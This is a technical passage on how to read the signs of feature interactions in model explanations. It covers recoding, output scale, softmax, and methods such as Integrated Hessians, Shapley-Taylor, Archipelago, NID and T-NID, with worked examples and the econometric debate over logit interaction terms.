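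If the numbers in the table were reductions in loss, every feature would have a redundancy of 2 and a synergy of 0. The unique values would distinguish the mechanisms: 0 for both features when either is enough, 0 and −2 when the second switches off the first, and −1 for both when they cancel. But these numbers describe accuracy, so a positive value means a better prediction, not a higher output. Aghilar and colleagues' proof also covers only a three-input version of XOR. They say the same problem arises when a model's interactions all involve three or more features, and other models need separate analysis.

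Redundancy can also mean that two features carry the same information in the data, but this does not imply an interaction between them. In the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, the interaction is zero even if the two features are nearly identical in every example. *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that when inputs are correlated, covariance terms can mix the features' synergy with the information they share. Researchers usually identify features with overlapping information using a separate measure, such as mutual information.

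### Recoding a feature

The sign of an interaction can change when a researcher relabels a feature, even though the model makes the same prediction for every person. Suppose a model predicts the number of cases of a disease per 1,000 people:

| | Not exposed to asbestos | Exposed to asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 1 | 3 |
| Smoker | 4 | 8 |

If 1 means "smoker" in one variable and "exposed" in the other, the interaction is $8 - 4 - 3 + 1 = +2$. If the researcher recodes the first variable so that 1 means "non-smoker", the interaction becomes $3 - 1 - 8 + 4 = -2$. Recoding the second variable as well, so that 1 means "not exposed", gives $1 - 3 - 4 + 8 = +2$, which restores the original sign.

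The cross partial derivative behaves the same way. Replacing $x_1$ with $1 - x_1$ multiplies it by −1, and replacing $x_2$ as well multiplies it by −1 again.

Methods that compare an input with a baseline don't depend on how the feature values are labeled, if the baseline describes the same person before and after recoding. But changing the baseline can have the same effect as recoding. The interaction is +2 for an exposed smoker compared with an unexposed non-smoker, but −2 for an exposed non-smoker compared with an unexposed smoker. Anyone who reports the sign therefore has to say which value of each feature counts as absent. This matters most for features with no natural absence, such as a patient's sex.

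### Changing the output scale

Changing the output's scale can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign. The function $\exp(x_1 + x_2)$ has a positive cross partial derivative everywhere, and its mixed finite difference between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is $(e-1)^2$, or about 2.95. Its logarithm, $x_1 + x_2$, ranks all inputs in the same order but has no interaction.

In the disease example, the interaction was +2 when the output was the number of cases. If the output is the logarithm of the number of cases, the interaction is

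$$\ln 8 - \ln 4 - \ln 3 + \ln 1 = \ln\tfrac{8}{12} \approx -0.41$$

From a baseline of 1 case, smoking alone adds 3 cases and asbestos alone adds 2, so adding these effects gives 6 cases for people exposed to both. Equivalently, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 4 and asbestos alone by 3, and multiplying these effects gives 12. The model predicts 8, which is more than the sum but less than the product.

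The chain rule shows where the extra interaction comes from. If $g$ is the function that changes the scale, then

$$\frac{\partial^2 g(f)}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = g'(f)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} + g''(f)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}$$

The last term is zero only when $g$ has no curvature or one of the sensitivities is zero. A single feature's sensitivity has no such term. It is only multiplied by $g'(f)$, so its sign stays the same whenever $g$ is increasing. Switching from prices to log prices therefore keeps the sign of every gradient but can change the signs of the interactions, so an analyst would need to recheck them. Softmax also changes the scale when it turns logits into probabilities.

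### Three ways to assign signed interactions

Most models have more than two features, so a method for measuring the interaction between a pair has to specify how to treat the other features. Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues, averages the cross partial derivative along a path. The Shapley-Taylor index, introduced in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020), averages finite differences over sets of other features. Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, scores the total effect of a group of interacting features. The table shows the results of all three for $f = -2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. This function gives the same four outputs as the overlapping criticisms.

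| Method | First feature | Second feature | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | −1.75 | −1.75 | +0.5 | −3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −2 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Archipelago | In the pair | In the pair | −3 | −3 |

#### Integrated Hessians

A feature's integrated gradients score is itself a function of the input. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients again, to feature $i$'s score, to find how much of it depends on feature $j$. For two different features this gives

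$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Reversing a feature's coding flips the sign of both the cross partial derivative and that feature's difference from the baseline, so the score stays the same. The scores for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ are equal, and the pair's total is their sum. A feature's own term, $\Gamma_{ii}$, is its integrated gradients score minus its interactions with all the other features. All the terms sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

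Janizek and colleagues call $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect, but it also contains part of the interaction. In the table, the pair receives half of the interaction of +1, and the other half goes to the two features' own terms. This can reverse the sign of $\Gamma_{ii}$. For $f = x_1x_2 - 0.1x_1$ at $(1,1)$, the first feature alone lowers the output by 0.1, but $\Gamma_{11}$ is +0.15. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) describes this term as more like a residual than a main effect.

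Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

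They also trained a model to predict how patients' leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax generally raised the predicted response, but it had a strong negative interaction with Artemisinin, which agreed with external data. The interaction was more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes.

#### The Shapley-Taylor index

When this index covers single features and pairs, a feature's own score is the change in output from adding it to the baseline. The score for a pair is a weighted average of finite differences:

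$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{\Delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is the finite difference for $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are present. The scores for all features and pairs sum to the output minus the baseline output.

The weights matter because a pair's interaction can change sign when other features change. Suppose three people vote, and the output is 1 if at least two vote yes. If the third person votes no, the other two have an interaction of +1, because neither yes vote is enough by itself. If the third person votes yes, their interaction is −1, because either vote is enough. The Shapley-Taylor index gives these cases weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so each pair scores +1/3. The older Shapley interaction index weights them equally, so each pair scores zero.

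A zero average accurately describes a pair whose interaction is positive in one of these two contexts and negative in the other, although Dhamdhere and colleagues consider zero the wrong answer for a function that depends entirely on interaction. Their better objection to the older index is that its scores need not sum to the change in output. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, the pairs receive a total of $1.5c$ instead of $c$. If we subtract these inflated interactions from the Shapley values to get main effects, the main effects are negative when $c$ is large, even though each feature alone adds 1.

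The index's scores for pairs also depend on the largest group it covers. Aghilar and colleagues state that the index gives zero to every pair in three-input XOR. This is true when it also covers groups of three, which then receive the whole interaction. When it covers only single features and pairs, the formula above divides the interaction among the pairs, giving each 1/6 in their example.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the index on a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston, with each feature's average value as its baseline. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When the predicted price was below average, for example, the features' own effects were negative and their interactions positive, as with the overlapping criticisms. Dhamdhere and colleagues suspect that the pairs were substitutes because the features were correlated.

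The results for film reviews are fractions of the total change in output, so a plus sign means that the interaction went in the same direction as the total change. For example, a word pair had an interaction of 0.778 in a sentence saying that fans of detective stories "won't be disappointed". In a sentence that lowered the score, a plus sign would mark a negative interaction.

#### Archipelago

Archipelago separates finding an interaction from scoring it. To find interactions, it calculates the finite difference for each pair twice, once with the other features at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. It squares both results and averages them, which discards the sign. It then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups, and gives each group $\mathcal{I}$ a signed score:

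$$\phi(\mathcal{I}) = f(x_{\mathcal{I}}, x'_{\text{rest}}) - f(x')$$

A group's score is the change in output when the group takes its actual values and everything else stays at the baseline. The groups' scores sum to the total change in output if no interactions remain between the groups. A negative score means that the group lowers the output, which is what most readers expect a negative sign to mean.

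Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu designed the method with phrases such as "bad, awful" in mind. Those two words have a positive interaction, but a reader who sees them coloured as positive will probably think the explanation is wrong. Using BERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews, the researchers compared several methods' scores for phrases with people's ratings of them. They included only the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores.

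| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.836 |
| Integrated gradients, summed over the phrase | 0.737 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 |

The results show that readers shouldn't interpret an interaction score as the sentiment of a phrase. Adding up ordinary signed contributions from integrated gradients, which doesn't separate out interactions, came much closer to people's ratings than any of the interaction scores. The low correlations don't show that the interaction scores have the wrong signs, because people rated how positive each phrase was, not how far it differed from the sum of its words.

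### Why ReLU networks need a smooth substitute

A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its output consists of flat pieces joined at sharp bends. Its second derivatives are zero on every piece and undefined at the bends, so a method that samples them along a path will find no interactions, even if the network has many. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other three corners of the unit square, so its finite difference is +1. But its cross partial derivative is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where it doesn't exist.

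Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_b(u) = \frac{1}{b}\log\big(1 + e^{bu}\big)$$

The number $b$ controls how sharp the bend is. SoftPlus spreads the bend over a range of inputs, so a path that crosses it passes through points where the second derivative is not zero. The network doesn't need retraining.

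A large $b$ keeps the function close to the original, but confines the bend to a narrow range that a coarse set of steps can miss. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed grows at most with the square of $b$. A small $b$ needs fewer steps but changes the function more. In the example above, the finite difference falls from 1 with ReLU to 0.86 with $b = 10$ and to 0.24 with $b = 1$. The sign stays positive here, but in a network with many units, smoothing could change the balance between positive and negative interactions. Comparing some finite differences of the smoothed network with those of the original would detect this, because finite differences work on ReLU networks without smoothing.

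### Finding interactions without a sign

A researcher who only wants to know which features interact doesn't need a sign. The survey by Tsang, Enouen and Liu gives a common test, which squares the cross partial derivative and averages the result over the data. As with single-feature scores, squaring prevents positive and negative values from cancelling but discards the sign.

Neural Interaction Detection, or NID, finds interactions from a network's weights without running the network on any particular input. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that two features can interact only if they both feed into some common hidden unit. They score each pair by adding up its strength at every unit $s$ in the first hidden layer:

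$$\omega_{ij} = \sum_s z_s \min\big(|w_{si}|, |w_{sj}|\big)$$

Here $w_{si}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to the unit. The factor $z_s$ measures the unit's possible influence on the output, using the absolute values of all the later weights. The strength uses the smaller of the two input weights, so it is zero if either feature has no connection to the unit.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu tested NID on networks trained on ten artificial functions with known interactions. NID averaged 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best older method in the comparison averaged 0.87.

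NID uses the absolute values of the weights, which removes the information that determines the sign. Two units that compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ have input weights of the same size, so NID gives the pair the same strength in both. The mixed finite difference between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ is +1 for $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and −1 for $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. A negative output weight on either unit would reverse the sign of its interaction without changing the strength.

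A later variant, T-NID, adds a rule for the sign. A user of the original method can instead calculate the finite difference for each of the pairs with the highest strengths, which takes four runs of the network per pair for a given setting of the other features.

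## Reading interaction signs in models with many classes

T-NID, the variant of NID with a rule for the sign, scores interactions with cross partial derivatives instead of weights. In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020) treat the sign differently in each kind of model. In regression, they square the cross partial because they want the overall strength of an interaction, regardless of which way it pushes the output. With two classes, they keep the sign that corresponds to the class of interest. With more than two classes, they square the cross partial of the output for the class of interest.

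They give a reason for squaring in regression, but not for keeping the sign with two classes and dropping it with three. In a model with three or more classes, the sign still shows whether the interaction raises or lowers the chosen output, and squaring removes that information. Perhaps they think the sign is needed only to identify a class. A two-class model with one output needs it for that, but in a larger model the user has already picked a class by picking its output.

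Whether a user keeps the sign can also depend on an arbitrary design choice. A two-class model may have a single output $p$, or two outputs, $p$ and $1-p$, whose interactions are equal and opposite. A user who treats the two-output model like any other model with one output per class will square the score and lose the sign, which they would have kept with a single output.

### How T-NID ranks interactions

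Cross partial derivatives require a smooth network. For regression, Lerman and colleagues replace each ReLU with a GELU, which has a similar shape but no sharp bend. For classification, they rely on softmax to make the output differentiable.

A cross partial describes the model at only one input, so T-NID averages it over four inputs: the examples closest to the mean, the minimum and the mode of the data, and one random example. A group of features can interact only if every smaller group within it also interacts. To find larger groups, T-NID therefore calculates the interaction of every pair, keeps the ten strongest, extends only those to groups of three, and continues this way up to groups of five.

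Lerman and colleagues tested T-NID on the ten artificial functions that Tsang, Cheng and Liu had used for NID. T-NID averaged 0.975 at ranking pairs, compared with 0.92 for NID and 0.89 for GLIDER, an earlier method based on cross partial derivatives. For groups of three, T-NID scored 0.76 and NID scored 0.08, but the correct answers in that test included only interactions that at least one of the two methods had found.

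All ten functions output a real number, so the results don't test the rules for classification. The test also measures only whether true interactions rank above false ones. A ranking that kept the signs would score badly because it would put strong negative interactions last.

The published pseudocode averages the cross partials over the four examples and has no squaring step. If squaring comes after averaging, cross partials with opposite signs at different examples still cancel.

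Lerman and colleagues applied T-NID to two classification problems, both about people with Parkinson's disease. One was to separate patients whose cognition declined quickly from those whose cognition declined slowly, and the other was to do the same for walking ability. For cognition, one of the strongest pairs was handedness and neck stiffness. Nobody knows which interactions are real in these data, so neither analysis can show whether the ranking is right. The cognition results are also open to doubt because the two strongest groups of three variables both contain "id_num", which looks like a patient's identification number. The listed strengths for groups of three or more are all positive, and Lerman and colleagues don't discuss whether an interaction favours fast or slow decline.

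### Taylor-CAM

The same paper extends Grad-CAM from single regions of an image to pairs. Its example is an automated driver that sees a yield sign. With a car passing, the sign means "stop", and with an empty road it means "go". Taylor-CAM therefore measures how much changing one region would alter the Grad-CAM importance of another:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_q x_{iq} \sum_k \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_{kq}\,\partial x_{jm}}$$

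Here $x_{iq}$ is the $q$th number in the network's internal representation of region $i$. The method then squares $S_{ij}$ because it treats a change of importance in either direction as significant. Lerman and colleagues found that using only $k = i$, which drops the innermost sum, worked as well or better.

Positive and negative terms can still cancel within a pair of regions because the square comes after the sums. $S_{ij}$ weights each derivative by the activity of region $i$, so it is not quite a cross partial. The car's influence on the yield sign can differ from the yield sign's influence on the car, but Lerman and colleagues add the two scores to simplify their pictures.

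Taylor-CAM was tested on a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as which shape is closest to the green square. The test used 20 correctly answered pictures per question and checked whether the top-scoring pair of regions matched the two relevant objects. For comparison, Grad-CAM's two highest-scoring regions were treated as its pair.

| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER |
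|---|---|---|---|
| Closest shape | 90% | 35% | 60% |
| Furthest shape | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| Number with the same shape | 60% | 40% | 45% |

With 20 pictures, the difference between 55 and 50 per cent is one picture. In a separate study, ten people looked at the top four pairs and guessed which question the network was answering. They were right 76, 55 and 48 per cent of the time with Taylor-CAM, compared with 44, 14 and 30 per cent with Grad-CAM.

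These tests involve a classifier with many possible answers, and they support Taylor-CAM as a way to find related objects. But they don't support the square in particular, because Lerman and colleagues never compared it with a signed score or tested whether a pair of regions counted for or against an answer. So there is no evidence for either classification rule as a way to handle the sign.

### The second derivatives of softmax

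To see what a sign would mean in a model with many classes, we can differentiate the softmax formula twice. The gradient of a class's log probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average over all classes. Differentiating again with respect to a second feature gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial^2 z_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial^2 z_k}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} - \text{Cov}_p\!\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}, \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

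The middle term is the average interaction in the logits, with each class weighted by its probability. The covariance appears because those weights also change when the second feature changes. Written out, it is

$$\text{Cov}_p = \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_j} - \left(\sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)\left(\sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

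It is positive when the two features tend to favour the same classes and negative when they favour different ones. Both subtracted terms are the same for every class.

The probability itself needs one more step, since $p_c$ is the exponential of $\log p_c$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 p_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = p_c\left[\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_j} + \frac{\partial^2 \log p_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]$$

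For a single feature, the gradients of $p_c$ and $\log p_c$ always have the same sign, so the user can explain either one. For a pair of features, this choice can change the sign of the interaction, because the product of the two features' gradients can outweigh the interaction in $\log p_c$.

A classifier's probabilities sum to one at every input, so the interactions between any two features sum to zero over the classes. If the interaction is positive for one class, it must be negative for at least one other. Whether two words interact positively can therefore be answered only for a specified class.

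Interactions in the logits have no such constraint. As with single features, adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the predictions, but it can change the interactions. For example, adding $-2x_1x_2$ lowers the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 2 in every logit. The difference between two classes' interactions stays the same, and it equals the interaction in the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

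The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so the first two terms in the formula for $\log p_c$ are zero almost everywhere and only the covariance is left. Every class then has the same log-probability interaction, whatever joint effects the network has learned.

Suppose that near some input the logits of a ReLU network for classes A, B and C are $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0, and that both features are 0 at that input, so each class has a probability of one third. No logit contains an interaction, since $x_1$ affects only A's logit and $x_2$ affects only B's. The covariance is −1/9, so the log-probability interaction is +1/9 for all three classes. The probability interactions are −1/27 for A, −1/27 for B and +2/27 for C. C's interaction is positive because raising either feature lowers C's probability, and C has less probability left to lose once the other feature has risen.

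Softmax makes the output of a ReLU network differentiable away from the bends, as Lerman and colleagues say, but the interaction it adds comes from competition between the classes. To recover the joint effects inside the logits, a user needs either smooth units, such as GELU or SoftPlus, or finite differences.

It isn't clear how far this affects Taylor-CAM. For a test on photographs containing cars and people, Lerman and colleagues removed a layer that averages over regions, because it "yields no higher-order derivatives". If a linear layer follows the average, the logits have no higher-order derivatives, but the probabilities would still have the covariance term. This suggests they differentiated the logits in this test, although their general argument relies on softmax.

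### One pair of features, many signs

A small classifier shows how easily the sign changes. It has two features and three classes, with logits

$$z_A = x_1x_2, \qquad z_B = 3x_1x_2, \qquad z_C = 0$$

The table shows its interactions for a small change at $(1,1)$. The last row shows the finite difference in probability between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
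| Probability at (1,1) | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Gradient of the probability, either feature | −0.19 | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| Interaction in the logit | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Interaction in the log probability | −2.35 | −0.35 | −3.35 |
| Interaction in the probability | +0.04 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Finite difference in the probability | −0.22 | +0.51 | −0.29 |

Class A's logit has an interaction of +1, which means that raising one feature makes the logit more responsive to the other. Class B's logit has an interaction of +3, and class C's has an interaction of 0. The probability-weighted average over the classes is 2.65 and the covariance is 0.71, so the interaction for A's log-probability is 1 − 2.65 − 0.71, or about −2.4. With logit differences, the sign for A depends on the comparison class. The interaction is −2 for A's logit minus B's and +1 for A's logit minus C's.

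The next reversal, from −2.35 to +0.04, is a floor effect. Suppose $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.1. The slope of $\log p_A$ with respect to $x_1$ goes from −1.65 to −1.88, so raising $x_1$ now removes a larger share of A's probability. But that probability has fallen from 0.114 to 0.097, so the larger share is a slightly smaller absolute amount, and the slope of $p_A$ goes from −0.188 to −0.182. Both features still lower A's probability, but each lowers it slightly less in absolute terms when the other is high.

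Both features raise class B's probability, which is already 0.844, so each has less room to raise it further when the other increases. Its probability interaction is the only negative one of the three, even though its logit interaction is the largest.

The finite differences reverse the signs of A and B again because they cover the whole distance from $(0,0)$. With either feature at zero, all three logits are zero and each class has a probability of one third, so neither feature changes the probabilities alone. Together they raise B's probability from 0.333 to 0.844 and lower A's from 0.333 to 0.114. Most of this change happens before the probability ceiling and floor matter. A's local probability interaction is negative until the product $x_1x_2$ reaches about 0.925, and B's is positive until about 0.77.

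All eight interaction signs for A and B are correct. Reporting "a positive interaction for A" would be correct for both the logit and the local change in probability, though for unrelated reasons, but it would mislead most readers into thinking that the two features together support A.

### The dispute over logit regression

Economists encountered this problem before researchers applied cross partials to neural networks. Logit regression is a two-outcome classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. To let two inputs interact, researchers add their product to this sum, with its own coefficient $\beta_{12}$, and traditionally read the interaction's sign from that coefficient. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction's effect on the predicted probability can have the opposite sign to $\beta_{12}$. Lerman and colleagues modelled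 their definition of an interaction on this article.

Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the formula, which is the two-class version of the one for $p_c$ above:

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = p(1-p)\big[\beta_{12} + (1-2p)(\beta_1 + \beta_{12}x_2)(\beta_2 + \beta_{12}x_1)\big]$$

The second term in the brackets remains even if $\beta_{12}$ is zero. When both inputs raise the probability, this term is positive if the probability is below one half and negative if it is above. The interaction can therefore have different signs for two people in the same dataset, and the usual significance test on $\beta_{12}$ doesn't test the interaction. Norton and colleagues report that 72 articles in 13 economics journals used interaction terms in nonlinear models between 1980 and 2000, and that none interpreted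 the coefficient correctly. Mize later found that 50 of 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* judged the interaction's significance from the coefficient alone.

The argument also applies to models with more than two outcomes. David (2004) recommended the 2003 article to a user of the statistics package Stata who was working with one such model, multinomial logit regression.

Calling the coefficient a mistake assumes that probability is the right scale, which others disputed. Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, used a survey of 2,211 American women to ask whether a college degree improved the chances of a high-status job more for white women or for black women. He worked with odds, the number of women with such a job for each woman without one. The table adds the same comparison on two other scales, calculated from his figures.

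| Scale | Effect of a degree, white women | Effect of a degree, black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | +0.47 | +0.36 | −0.11 |
| Log odds | +0.90 | +1.29 | +0.39 |
| Probability | +0.199 | +0.211 | +0.012 |

A degree increased white women's odds by a larger amount, but it multiplied black women's odds by 3.65 and white women's by only 2.47. Buis considers both descriptions accurate. The multiplicative comparison controls for the much lower starting odds of black women without a degree, and the researcher has to decide whether the question calls for that. The interaction on the multiplicative scale wasn't statistically significant, so the example is more useful for showing how scale affects interpretation than for drawing conclusions about the job market.

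Buis also favored multiplicative effects because standard software reported them without extra programming. Dow, Norton and Donahoe replied that newer Stata commands had made effects on the probability much easier to calculate, so the choice between the two kinds of effect depends mainly on the research question.

In *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, Simonsohn (2017) suggests how to make that choice. He calls an interaction "conceptual" if one input changes the influence of another, and "mechanical" if it arises only because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. In his example the logit is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.25x_1x_2$, so the conceptual interaction is positive. But raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds about 0.17 to the probability when $x_2$ is 1 and only about 0.09 when $x_2$ is 2, because the probability is then already close to 1.

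For a practical question, he recommends using the effect on the probability. If a school wants to know whether texting parents about missed homework will get a student an A, it matters that the best students would get one anyway. The coefficient is better for a researcher who uses grades only as a sign of how involved students are, because the ceiling on grades hides differences in involvement.

Reporting an average interaction effect does not solve the problem. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, argued that tests of interaction effects are not necessarily informative and proposed examining the effects without testing them. According to Simonsohn, Greene objects that an average means little when the interaction is positive for some people and negative for others, and would rather plot the effect at every value. When asked whether the cross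 partial was the only proper test, Gelman (2013) answered that no single summary fully describes a nonlinear model.

Simonsohn's advice needs a change to apply to a classifier with many classes. In a two-outcome logit regression, $\beta_{12}$ already compares one outcome with its only alternative. With three or more classes, the interaction in a single logit is arbitrary, because adding the same function of the inputs to every logit can change it without changing the predicted probabilities. The interaction in the difference between two logits corresponds to his conceptual interaction, and the user has to specify both classes.

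### Additive models with many classes

A generalised additive model is a classifier in which each logit is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. People use these models because they can look at the curves directly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, showed that the curves can mislead when there are more than two classes. They plotted six models with one feature and three classes. All three curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third, yet all six make identical predictions. In each, class A's probability rises with the feature while those of B and C fall.

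Their remedy, called API, takes each feature and adds the same function to every class's curve. This can't affect the predictions, so API can use whichever function makes the curves easiest to read. Each class's curve must rise where the average log probability of that class rises, and fall where it falls. Among the functions that meet this condition, API uses the one that makes the curves smoothest.

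Such a function always exists because the gradients of the logits and of the log probabilities differ by the same amount for every class. Ranking the classes by how fast their logits rise therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how fast their log probabilities rise, so a single shift can give all the curves the right direction.

Zhang and colleagues tried API on records of nearly four million births in the United States in 2011. Their model classified infants as alive, dead from one of ten listed causes, or dead from any other cause. Analysts usually fix the curve for "alive" at zero and measure every other class against it. In plots drawn this way, the curves for all eleven death classes fell as birthweight rose to three kilograms. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risk didn't differ more between causes. After API, the risk of dying in an accident was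 lower for the smallest babies, and the risk from congenital malformations peaked at 1.5 kilograms.

Both sets of curves describe the same model. Suppose 99 per cent of larger babies survive and 0.1 per cent die in accidents, while only 50 per cent of the smallest survive and 0.08 per cent die in accidents. Accidental deaths are then less common among the smallest babies, but more common relative to survival: they equal 0.16 per cent of the number of survivors, compared with 0.10 per cent for larger babies. The plots misled the expert because they showed risk relative to survival, and the expert took this for the risk itself.

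API covers only single-feature curves. Zhang and colleagues were working on a version for pairs, and the softmax formulas show what such a version could achieve. The interactions in the logits and in the log probabilities also differ by the same amount for every class, so adding the same function to every logit can make their signs match at any input. In the three-class example, adding a function with an interaction of −3.35 changes the logit interactions from +1, +3 and 0 to −2.35, −0.35 and −3.35.

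No shift can do the same for probabilities. Their interactions in the example are +0.04, −0.19 and +0.15, so the shifted logits would need a negative interaction for B and positive ones for A and C. But B has the largest logit interaction, and a shared shift can't change the order. A designer who wants readable interaction plots therefore has to choose between the probability and its logarithm, which wasn't necessary for single-feature plots.

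### What squaring protects and what it hides

Squaring is a reasonable choice for finding interactions. It puts strong negative interactions near the top of a list, and the score stays the same if a researcher recodes a feature.

Squaring the interactions doesn't make the other choices unnecessary. In the three-class example, the squared logit interactions are 1, 9 and 0 for A, B and C. Adding $-3x_1x_2$ to every logit changes them to 4, 0 and 9 without changing the model's predictions, so B, which had the strongest interaction, now appears to have none. The squared probability interactions, about 0.002, 0.037 and 0.023, don't depend on the shift, but they do depend on how close each class's probability is to 0 or 1.

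A square of the probability interaction can also report interactions that the logits don't contain. In a two-class model with a linear logit, the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\beta_i\beta_j$$

At any one input, the factor multiplying the coefficients is the same for every pair. With coefficients of 3, 2 and −1, the squares rank the pairs by 36, 9 and 4, so the strongest "interaction" is between the two features with the largest individual effects. A ReLU classifier with two classes behaves the same way within each of its linear pieces. This is a more serious problem for T-NID's rule than the missing sign, because it affects the ranking of pairs, the one thing squaring is supposed to do well. Scoring the difference between two logits of a smooth network avoids this problem.

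When explaining a prediction, losing the sign is the more serious problem. Suppose the automated driver has two classes, "stop" and "go". A car and a yield sign together raise the probability of "stop" and lower the probability of "go" by the same amount, so the squared interaction is identical for both. An engineer who asks why the vehicle kept going would see the car and the yield sign highlighted, as if they had supported that decision. With three or more classes, squaring also hides which classes an interaction makes more likely and which it makes less likely. Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, also uses the output for the correct class in a multi-class model, but it keeps the sign and so avoids this problem.

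As with NID, a user can rank pairs by size and then calculate signs for the few that matter, taking each sign from the same output and inputs as the size.

### An order of reading

To interpret a signed interaction, a reader can first identify the class, then the alternative it is compared with, the scale and the baseline. The reader can then look at the main effects before the sign. The table shows these steps for class A in the three-class example.

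| | Against B | Among all classes, locally | Among all classes, from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A | A | A |
| Alternative | B | B and C together | B and C together |
| Scale | Log of the probability ratio | Probability | Probability |
| Baseline | None, small changes at (1,1) | None, small changes at (1,1) | (0,0) |
| Effect of each feature | −2 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Interaction | −2 | +0.04 | −0.22 |
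| Meaning | Each feature strengthens the other's push from A to B | Each feature slightly weakens the other's push against A | Neither matters alone, but together they lower A |

The sign of an interaction depends on the class being explained, because interactions in the probabilities must have different signs for different classes unless all of them are zero. It also depends on the alternative class. For example, A's interaction can be −2 against B and +1 against C. For a question about one decision, such as why the model preferred B to A, the log of the probability ratio is usually the best scale, since it is unbounded and doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. For a question about risk, the probability is better, because the effects of its bounds at 0 and 1 are relevant to the answer.

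The baseline determines whether the score measures the effect of a small change in two features or their whole effect. Janizek and colleagues point out that a network computing XOR can be flat at all four possible inputs, so every cross partial there is zero even though the output depends entirely on the interaction. T-NID takes its cross partials at actual examples, so it can miss such interactions too. A finite difference detects the interaction, but measures it relative to a baseline that the user has to justify.

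The reader needs the main effects to interpret the sign, as with the overlapping criticisms. In the middle column of the table, +0.04 means that two features counting against A weaken each other, not that they support A.
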